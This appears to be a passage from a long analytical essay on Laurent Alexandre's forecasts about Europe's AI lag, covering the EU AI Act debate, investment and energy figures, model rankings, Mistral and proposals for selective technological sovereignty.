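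Two exemptions weaken the charge that Europe is castrating its innovators. The European Commission points out that the Act does not cover research, development and prototyping before a release. Companies that publish free and open-source models are also exempt from most of the duties for general-purpose models, unless the model poses a "systemic risk", according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from VLAIO, the Flemish innovation agency. The Act presumes such a risk when developers use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model. The heaviest duties therefore fall on the largest models, most of which American companies make, though a European company that caught up would have to meet them too.

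### The arguments over the law

European companies objected to the Act while it was still a draft. Arthur Mensch, head of the new French start-up Mistral AI, warned about it at the VivaTech trade fair in June 2023, and 150 business leaders and scientists signed an open letter, as Jacquemelle recounts in *L'AI Act* (2023). That autumn Mensch argued that the EU should regulate products, not the models inside them. He compared models to programming languages, which nobody regulates even though criminals can use them to write malicious software. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a model has abilities that its developer has trained and tested, and a company that builds a product on it may be unable to examine them.

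The French government took a similar line. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for the developers of such models instead of binding rules. On 11 December, three days after the deal on the Act, Macron called the agreed text "not a good idea" and said it could endanger Europe's competitiveness, according to Brussels Signal's *EU’s AI regulation framework ‘not a good idea’, Macron says* (2023). France still voted for the Act in 2024.

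Supporters answered that companies need to know the rules. Futuribles' *The European Union agrees on AI Act* reports that Thierry Breton, the French commissioner responsible, celebrated the deal by saying that the EU was the first continent to set "clear rules" for AI. One law for 27 countries should also help start-ups, which had long complained about Europe's divided market. The Irish Times' *Will regulation help or hinder AI innovation in Europe?* (2023) suggested that balanced rules could give Mistral an advantage over American companies, presumably because customers would trust it more. Barichella (2025) called the Act an imperfect but genuine attempt by democratic institutions to regain control of the sector, and thought it could become a reference for other countries.

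The rules have proved less certain than promised. The Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to apply, and delayed them by more than a year. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, legislators wanted the necessary technical standards to be ready first. The delay gave companies that had waited more time to prepare, but those that had prepared on time had already spent the money.

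American companies did not act as if Europe had helped them. Altman said in 2023 that OpenAI might have to withdraw ChatGPT from Europe if it could not comply, though he soon took this back. But in franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026), Mensch made an argument close to Alexandre's, accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of asking for regulation to stop competitors from catching up. Mensch has an interest too, since his company would have to follow the same rules. And an American company that wants some regulation does not necessarily want the European kind.

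### What the dates allow

Europe was behind long before the Act. In 2022 private investors put 47.4 billion dollars into AI in the United States, 13.4 billion in China and 6.6 billion in the EU, according to La Grande Conversation (2024). Over the previous decade the totals were 241 billion, 95 billion and about 16 billion. The United Kingdom alone attracted 18 billion in that decade, more than the whole EU, even though it applied EU law for most of the period. European regulation therefore cannot be the main reason the EU attracted so little.

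Alexandre could reply that he said only that the Act would widen the gap. His other examples from the interview, including the decline of the Ariane rocket and Europe's defeat in cloud computing, are failures the Act could not have caused. But nobody can yet measure the effect of the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, which do not apply until December 2027 and August 2028. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the EU has been able to enforce them only since August 2026.

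But businesses do not wait for a deadline to respond to a law. A founder who read the Commission's proposal in 2021 might have dropped a hiring tool or started the company in the United States, and a list of dates would not show that decision. A good test would compare European investment in uses that the Act treats as high-risk with investment in those it does not, before and after April 2021. Comparing Europe with America would not work, because the boom that followed ChatGPT sent huge sums to a few American companies for reasons unrelated to European law.

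The evidence on whether the Act holds back Europe's economy is so far indirect. Charistakis (2025) relied on earlier regulations, economic forecasts, the opinions of businesses and comparisons with other countries. The Commission presented its Omnibus proposal as part of a programme to lighten burdens and strengthen competitiveness, a partial concession to the critics that does not show how large the burden was.

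Delayed products are the most visible drawback. Atlantico's *Siri / UE* (2026) warned in June that Europeans might get some major AI features late or never. The AI Act is not necessarily to blame for such delays. When Apple held back its AI features from EU users in 2024, it blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law aimed at the largest platforms. Those features reached Europe the following spring. In that case a European law did delay an American product, but Apple was among the companies to which Alexandre said Europe was giving a gift.

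Alexandre also oversimplified the comparison with other countries. Boursorama's *Europe, Chine, États‑Unis* (2026) observes that the EU, the United States and China all combine regulation with industrial policy. China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, a year before the AI Act came into force, and Chinese companies continued to develop competitive models under them.

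## 2025 and 2026: investment, sovereignty and who leads in AI

In 2025 Alexandre returned to education, the subject of much of his 2017 speech. He and Olivier Babeau, who heads the think tank Institut Sapiens, published *Ne faites plus d'études* ("Stop Studying"), which attacks universities that ignore AI. In an interview about the book with Nicolas de Pape, *Face à l’IA, l’université envoie nos enfants au casse-pipe*, Alexandre said that if he were 18 he would start a company at once. De Pape's introduction mentions Europe's "irreversible marginalisation" and its digital colonisation. Alexandre had been saying much the same since 2017.

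On 7 April 2026 Alexandre and his co-author appeared before a fact-finding mission of the Assemblée nationale, where Alexandre said that people were massively underestimating AI. He criticised Luc Julia, an engineer who helped create Apple's assistant Siri, for being too reassuring. Alexandre's main example was programming, which supported his point well because AI could by then do work that takes a skilled programmer hours.

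By November he was promoting another co-written book, *IA, la présidentielle de la dernière chance* ("AI, the Last-Chance Presidential Election"), about the French election of 2027. In an interview with Jérôme Colombain (2026), *Nous devons limoger tous les hauts fonctionnaires qui ne comprennent pas l'IA*, he said every senior official who does not understand AI should be dismissed. He also said AI would surpass all humans in 2027, although in the fuller text, *Les politiques sont perdus face à l'IA*, he said "almost all". Around 2024 he had told Revue Politique et Parlementaire that AI would overtake the human brain within 1,000 to 2,000 days, or roughly 2027 to 2029.

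He complained to Colombain that many politicians never use AI and only repeat their advisers' notes. He said that the next president would be in office when superintelligence arrived, and that France must therefore also replace ministers, prefects, ambassadors and the heads of its education districts. He did not say how to decide who understands AI, and he did not solve the problem he had raised in 2018, that people with this knowledge can earn far more in private companies.

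Alexandre thought AI might govern better than politicians, but that giving it power would be extremely dangerous. He wanted to ban it from improving itself without control or making decisions without human permission. These limits are hard to reconcile with his attacks on European regulation. The companies closest to building such systems are American and Chinese, and France can impose limits on them only through an international agreement or through rules for companies selling in Europe, such as the AI Act, which he had called a gift to the Americans.

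### The right countries, but only some of the right companies

Alexandre's forecast of which countries would lead in AI has held up well. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, said in a February 2025 speech that eight of the ten leading language models came from the United States and two from China, according to SKEMA Publika (2025), a business school's think tank. As of December 2026, the strongest models are still American, and the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are Chinese.

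The companies have changed more. The scores and overall ranks below come from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, which combines many tests into its Intelligence Index.

| Company | Group | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Neither | First, with Claude Fable 5.2 (score 65) |
| OpenAI | Neither | Second, with GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Google | GAFAM | Third, with Gemini 4 Neon |
| Meta | GAFAM | Well behind, with Muse Wonder (score 44) |
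| Moonshot | Neither | Leads open-weight models with Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Alibaba | BATX | Says its Qwen4-Max rivals the American leaders |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot belong to neither GAFAM nor BATX, and none had a popular consumer product in 2017. But the older giants still profit from them. Amazon and Google invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and rent it computing power. Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after a restructuring in October 2025, and Alibaba is an investor in Moonshot. Alexandre's "black hole of value" therefore still draws money to several of the companies he named, even when a newcomer builds the better model.

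Le Picard (2026), in *Politique étrangère*, similarly compares the economic power of the technology giants to that of some states. He argues that value is moving away from owning physical assets and towards control. AI only partly fits that description, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft earn money from Anthropic and OpenAI partly by owning very expensive data centres.

Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, is Europe's best-known developer of language models. The deputy Isabelle Rauch called it an exception in generative AI when she opened a hearing with its head, Arthur Mensch, in May 2026, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026). In September 2025 Mistral raised 1.7 billion euros, 1.3 billion of it from ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines. The deal valued Mistral at 11.7 billion euros, about twice as much as in June 2024. Anne Bouverot, President Macron's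 special envoy for AI, told L'Opinion that ASML would not have invested in an AI start-up two or three years earlier. She thought Europeans were increasingly motivated by the fear of falling behind. ASML's head, Christophe Fouquet, denied that he had chosen Mistral for the sake of sovereignty.

Alexandre had told Revue Politique et Parlementaire that Mistral showed France had significant research potential, but that he still expected Europe to remain a consumer of technology, and so far he has been right about both.

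### Does data still decide?

Meta is the best test of Alexandre's claim that whoever holds the data leads. In 2017 he gave the example of the photographs people upload to Facebook. Meta still has billions of users, but its model scored 21 points below Anthropic's, a company that started in 2021 with no users. Google is near the top and has enormous amounts of data, but it also designs its own AI chips and has long employed many of the field's best researchers, so its success does not show which advantage mattered most.

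A company can train a leading model without a large platform because it can get the training data in other ways. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a huge collection of web pages, books and computer code, much of which any well-funded company can collect or buy. They then pay people to write and grade answers. They also have the model attempt mathematics and programming problems whose solutions a computer can check, and reinforce the successful attempts, which lets them use computing power to create training data.

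Computing power costs money and uses a lot of electricity, so capital and energy now matter more than Alexandre allowed in 2017. Talent matters too. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, Mensch from Google DeepMind, and Mistral's other two founders from Facebook's Paris laboratory. Facebook's Delphine Reyre said at the 2017 hearing that this laboratory kept French scientists in the country, and Mistral's founding is evidence for her claim.

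Chinese companies show that a shortage of computing power is not always decisive. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, yet Moonshot and DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, have built models that trail the American leaders by months. Engineers can partly make up for scarce chips by using them more efficiently. But in *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario about Europe's future, some of the more cautious experts point out that American laboratories find such efficiencies too.

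Data still helps once a company has customers, because their questions and corrections show what to improve. OpenAI can now learn from more than a billion weekly users, but it won them with a good product, as Olivier Ezratty said in 2018 that Google had done. Private industrial data may matter more, because a general model cannot learn from the web how a particular aircraft engine wears out. European manufacturers hold a lot of this kind of data.

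### How far behind Europe's investment is

Private investment figures strongly support Alexandre's complaint about money. Stanford University's AI Index put private AI investment in 2024 at 109.1 billion dollars in the United States, 9.3 billion in China and 4.5 billion in the United Kingdom, the leading European country. The American total had more than doubled in two years. China's figure leaves out much of what its state and large companies spend. Alibaba alone promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about 53 billion dollars, on cloud computing and AI over three years from February 2025.

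French start-ups of every kind raised 7.3 billion euros in 2025, up from 2.1 billion in 2016, according to figures from the consultancy EY reported in Maddyness (2026). The total had peaked at 13.5 billion in 2022. In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares on the Nasdaq at 83 dollars each, above the expected range, in a record stock-market listing, according to a caption in Gaven (2026), *Souveraineté et énergie, comment l'IA redessine l'emploi et la stratégie industrielle*. No European AI company has raised money on that scale.

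The International Energy Agency estimated that the United States accounted for 45 per cent of the electricity used by the world's data centres in 2024, China for 25 per cent and Europe for 15 per cent. These shares include ordinary services such as email and film streaming, and the gap in AI computing is probably wider. *Europe 2031* gives 17.3 gigawatts for the United States and 1.4 for Europe, a ratio of more than twelve to one. It is a scenario, and so a weak source for exact numbers, but even at half that ratio Europe would have far less capacity to train and run large models.

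Alexandre made a less careful comparison when he told Revue Politique et Parlementaire that Amazon's research budget exceeded 70 billion dollars a year, twenty times that of the CNRS, France's national research organisation. Amazon's published figure includes the cost of running its online shops and computing infrastructure, while the CNRS funds research in subjects from archaeology to particle physics. He drew a better comparison between France and two other countries, South Korea and Israel, which he said spent 5 per cent of national income on research, more than twice the French share.

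Low investment is also partly a result of Europe's lag, because investors give the most money to companies that already lead.

### What France and Europe have promised

French announcements since 2025 have involved much larger sums than the 1.5 billion euros of the 2018 strategy, but the sums measure different things.

| Announcement | Sum | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Paris AI summit, February 2025 | 109 billion euros | Pledges, mostly private, for AI projects in France over several years |
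| French government, June 2026 | 655 million euros | Planned investment in AI |
| 80 companies, December 2026 | More than 3 billion euros | About 30 proposed projects |
| Eight European groups, December 2026 | Up to 150 billion euros a year | Extra European GDP forecast for 2030–2035 |

These sums are pledges rather than records of spending. A company needs a site, permits, a grid connection and chips before it can turn a pledge into a working data centre, and it can withdraw if demand is lower than expected.

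Much of the 109 billion was to come from abroad, including 30 to 50 billion from the United Arab Emirates and 20 billion from the Canadian investor Brookfield. France can gain computing power from foreign investment without gaining control over it. Cédric O, a former digital minister, had warned a Senate inquiry that the European Commission might subsidise data centres in Europe that European companies do not own. When a deputy asked him about this in 2026, he told the Assemblée nationale that Europe's lag in cloud computing was probably among its biggest problems, for its technology, economy and sovereignty. He was an early adviser to Mistral, which would gain from a preference for European suppliers, but he is right to distinguish between where a data centre is located and who owns it.

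The government's 655 million euros came to less than 1 per cent of the summit pledges. Atlantico's *Mistral peut-il sauver l’Europe de son retard sur l’IA ?* (2026) called the sum derisory beside the hundreds of billions that Americans were investing, and possibly too late. That comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets a government's budget against the spending of private companies, but Europe has few private companies that could make up the difference. In July, Atlantico's *La France peut encore rattraper son retard en matière d’IA* (2026) described the Plan Prométhée, a further French programme for computing infrastructure.

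Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced the agreement of December 2026, under which Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens would work together on AI. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*, Mistral and ASML will develop computing capacity, while BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML will create large centres for designing chips. Mistral will also work with Airbus on low-emission aircraft and with BMW and Siemens on models for designing and testing vehicles.

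In 2018, Alexandre cited two of the eight, Nokia and Airbus, as examples of European decline and dependence. The 150 billion euros a year that the French presidency forecasts would be less than 1 per cent of the EU's economy, and the forecast depends on projects that have barely begun.

Macron also asked for more public and private investment and warned companies against replacing young employees with AI assistants, according to Euronews' *Emmanuel Macron appelle l’Europe à accélérer ses investissements dans l’IA* (2026). He and Alexandre now both worry about young people, but Alexandre wants to change what they learn.

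### Why Europe fell behind

Alexandre told Revue Politique et Parlementaire that regulation was Europe's "industrial specialisation". French politicians have come closer to this view. Horizons (2025), the party of the former prime minister Édouard Philippe, says excessive rules obstruct breakthrough innovations. FW.MEDIA's *IA : l’Europe n’a plus un problème de diagnostic* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, told a meeting of employers that Europe had moved on from a logic of regulation. The outlet concluded that Europe knew what was wrong but had trouble acting on it.

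François Bitouzet, who runs the VivaTech trade fair, gives more weight to fragmented markets, limited investment and the departure of talent to the United States, much as Laurence Boone had in 2018. He was speaking to the Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group, for its *Europe's Tech Moment*. Alexandre agrees about money and talent, but he did not mention the divided market in his interview with *Revue Politique et Parlementaire*, where he blamed public hostility to technology and the lack of a geopolitical vision.

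The direction of European research may matter as much as its budget. Companies in Europe risk a "middle-technology trap", according to La Grande Conversation's *Échelle, vitesse et dépendance* (2026), in which they focus their research spending on improving established products, such as cars, and spend too little on new fields such as software and AI. If that is right, the bigger research budget Alexandre demands would not be enough, because the extra money could go to the same industries.

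Olivier Perroquin, head of the cybersecurity start-up AnozrWay, told Maddyness that French public bodies buy too little from start-ups. A large public contract gives a young company revenue and a reference to show other customers, without the state having to guess which technology will win. Perroquin would benefit from such contracts, but so would Mistral, and France could change its public purchasing fairly quickly.

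Energy explains less of the AI lag in France than in the rest of Europe. Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness found that European industry paid two to three times as much for electricity as American industry. But France exports large amounts of nuclear power, which is one reason investors chose it for data centres. France was still far behind in AI, so cheap and plentiful electricity can't be enough to catch up.

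### Catching up, or choosing where to depend

Alexandre is closest to those who want Europe to catch up with the leaders. *Financer les infrastructures pour une IA européenne compétitive* (Doan, Levy and Storchan, February 2025) called for massive, coordinated investment in AI infrastructure, which it compared to electricity and the internet. In Euronews' *Europe n’a que 12 à 18 mois pour rattraper les US* (2026), the EU's special envoy for industrial AI strategy gave Europe 12 to 18 months to catch up and asked for simpler rules, faster certification and more investment. A large data centre usually takes longer than that to plan and build, so if the deadline is right, Europe has probably missed it for computing power. The deadline may only be meant to hurry politicians, like many of Alexandre's own deadlines.

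In *Le décrochage technologique européen*, Colin (2025) warns anyone who hopes to repeat the American path. He argues that Europe seriously tried to compete with the United States and China in the 2010s and has little to show for it besides Spotify. He wants a realistic strategy for the new cycle that AI has opened.

Le Grand Continent's *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective* (2026) presents selective sovereignty as a third way between the illusion of complete independence and resignation to "vassalisation". The aim is to choose which dependencies to reduce and which to accept. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued along similar lines at the December summit, saying that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year and that Europe should invest where dependence was most dangerous.

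Europe would start with several leading suppliers of chipmaking equipment. ASML dominates the market for the machines that print circuits on advanced chips, and the German company Carl Zeiss makes their optics. According to The Innovator, the Dutch company ASM International has about 55 per cent of the market for atomic layer deposition, which builds up extremely thin films on a chip, and Austria's EV Group has 56 per cent of the market for bonding silicon wafers. Alexandre had told Revue Politique et Parlementaire that Europe was losing the battle in every technology except aeronautics. He overlooked these companies. American and Chinese chipmakers depend on them, which is a serious objection to calling Europe a digital colony.

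Companies such as ASML give Europe less power than their market shares suggest. The Dutch government has restricted ASML's exports to China under American pressure, and Europe would hurt its own companies if it cut off American customers. Selective sovereignty also requires governments to agree on what to give up, which may be harder than agreeing on a list of priorities.

Specialised models are a cheaper option, and the projects of Airbus, BMW and Siemens suggest a move towards them. Alexandre's argument about data favours Europe here, because these manufacturers have records that OpenAI and Anthropic lack. But developers often build a specialised model on top of a general one, so the manufacturer may still depend on an American or Chinese supplier. Open-weight models reduce that risk, since a European company can run them on its own machines without sending its data abroad. The company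 can keep using a model it has downloaded, but a developer such as Moonshot may decide not to publish its next one.

In 2018, Alexandre had already rejected stricter enforcement against foreign platforms as a sufficient answer, saying that regulating the giants would not create a European one. Bradford (2026) adds that governments hesitate to limit the power of technology companies because they see these companies as essential to economic and national security, and that the rivalry between the United States and China makes governments more hesitant. Alexandre's language of technological war may add to this hesitation. Riekeles and Ryan wanted to enforce the rule against reusing data for an unrelated purpose, but that would affect Google and Meta more than Anthropic or Moonshot, which did not grow out of advertising or social networks.
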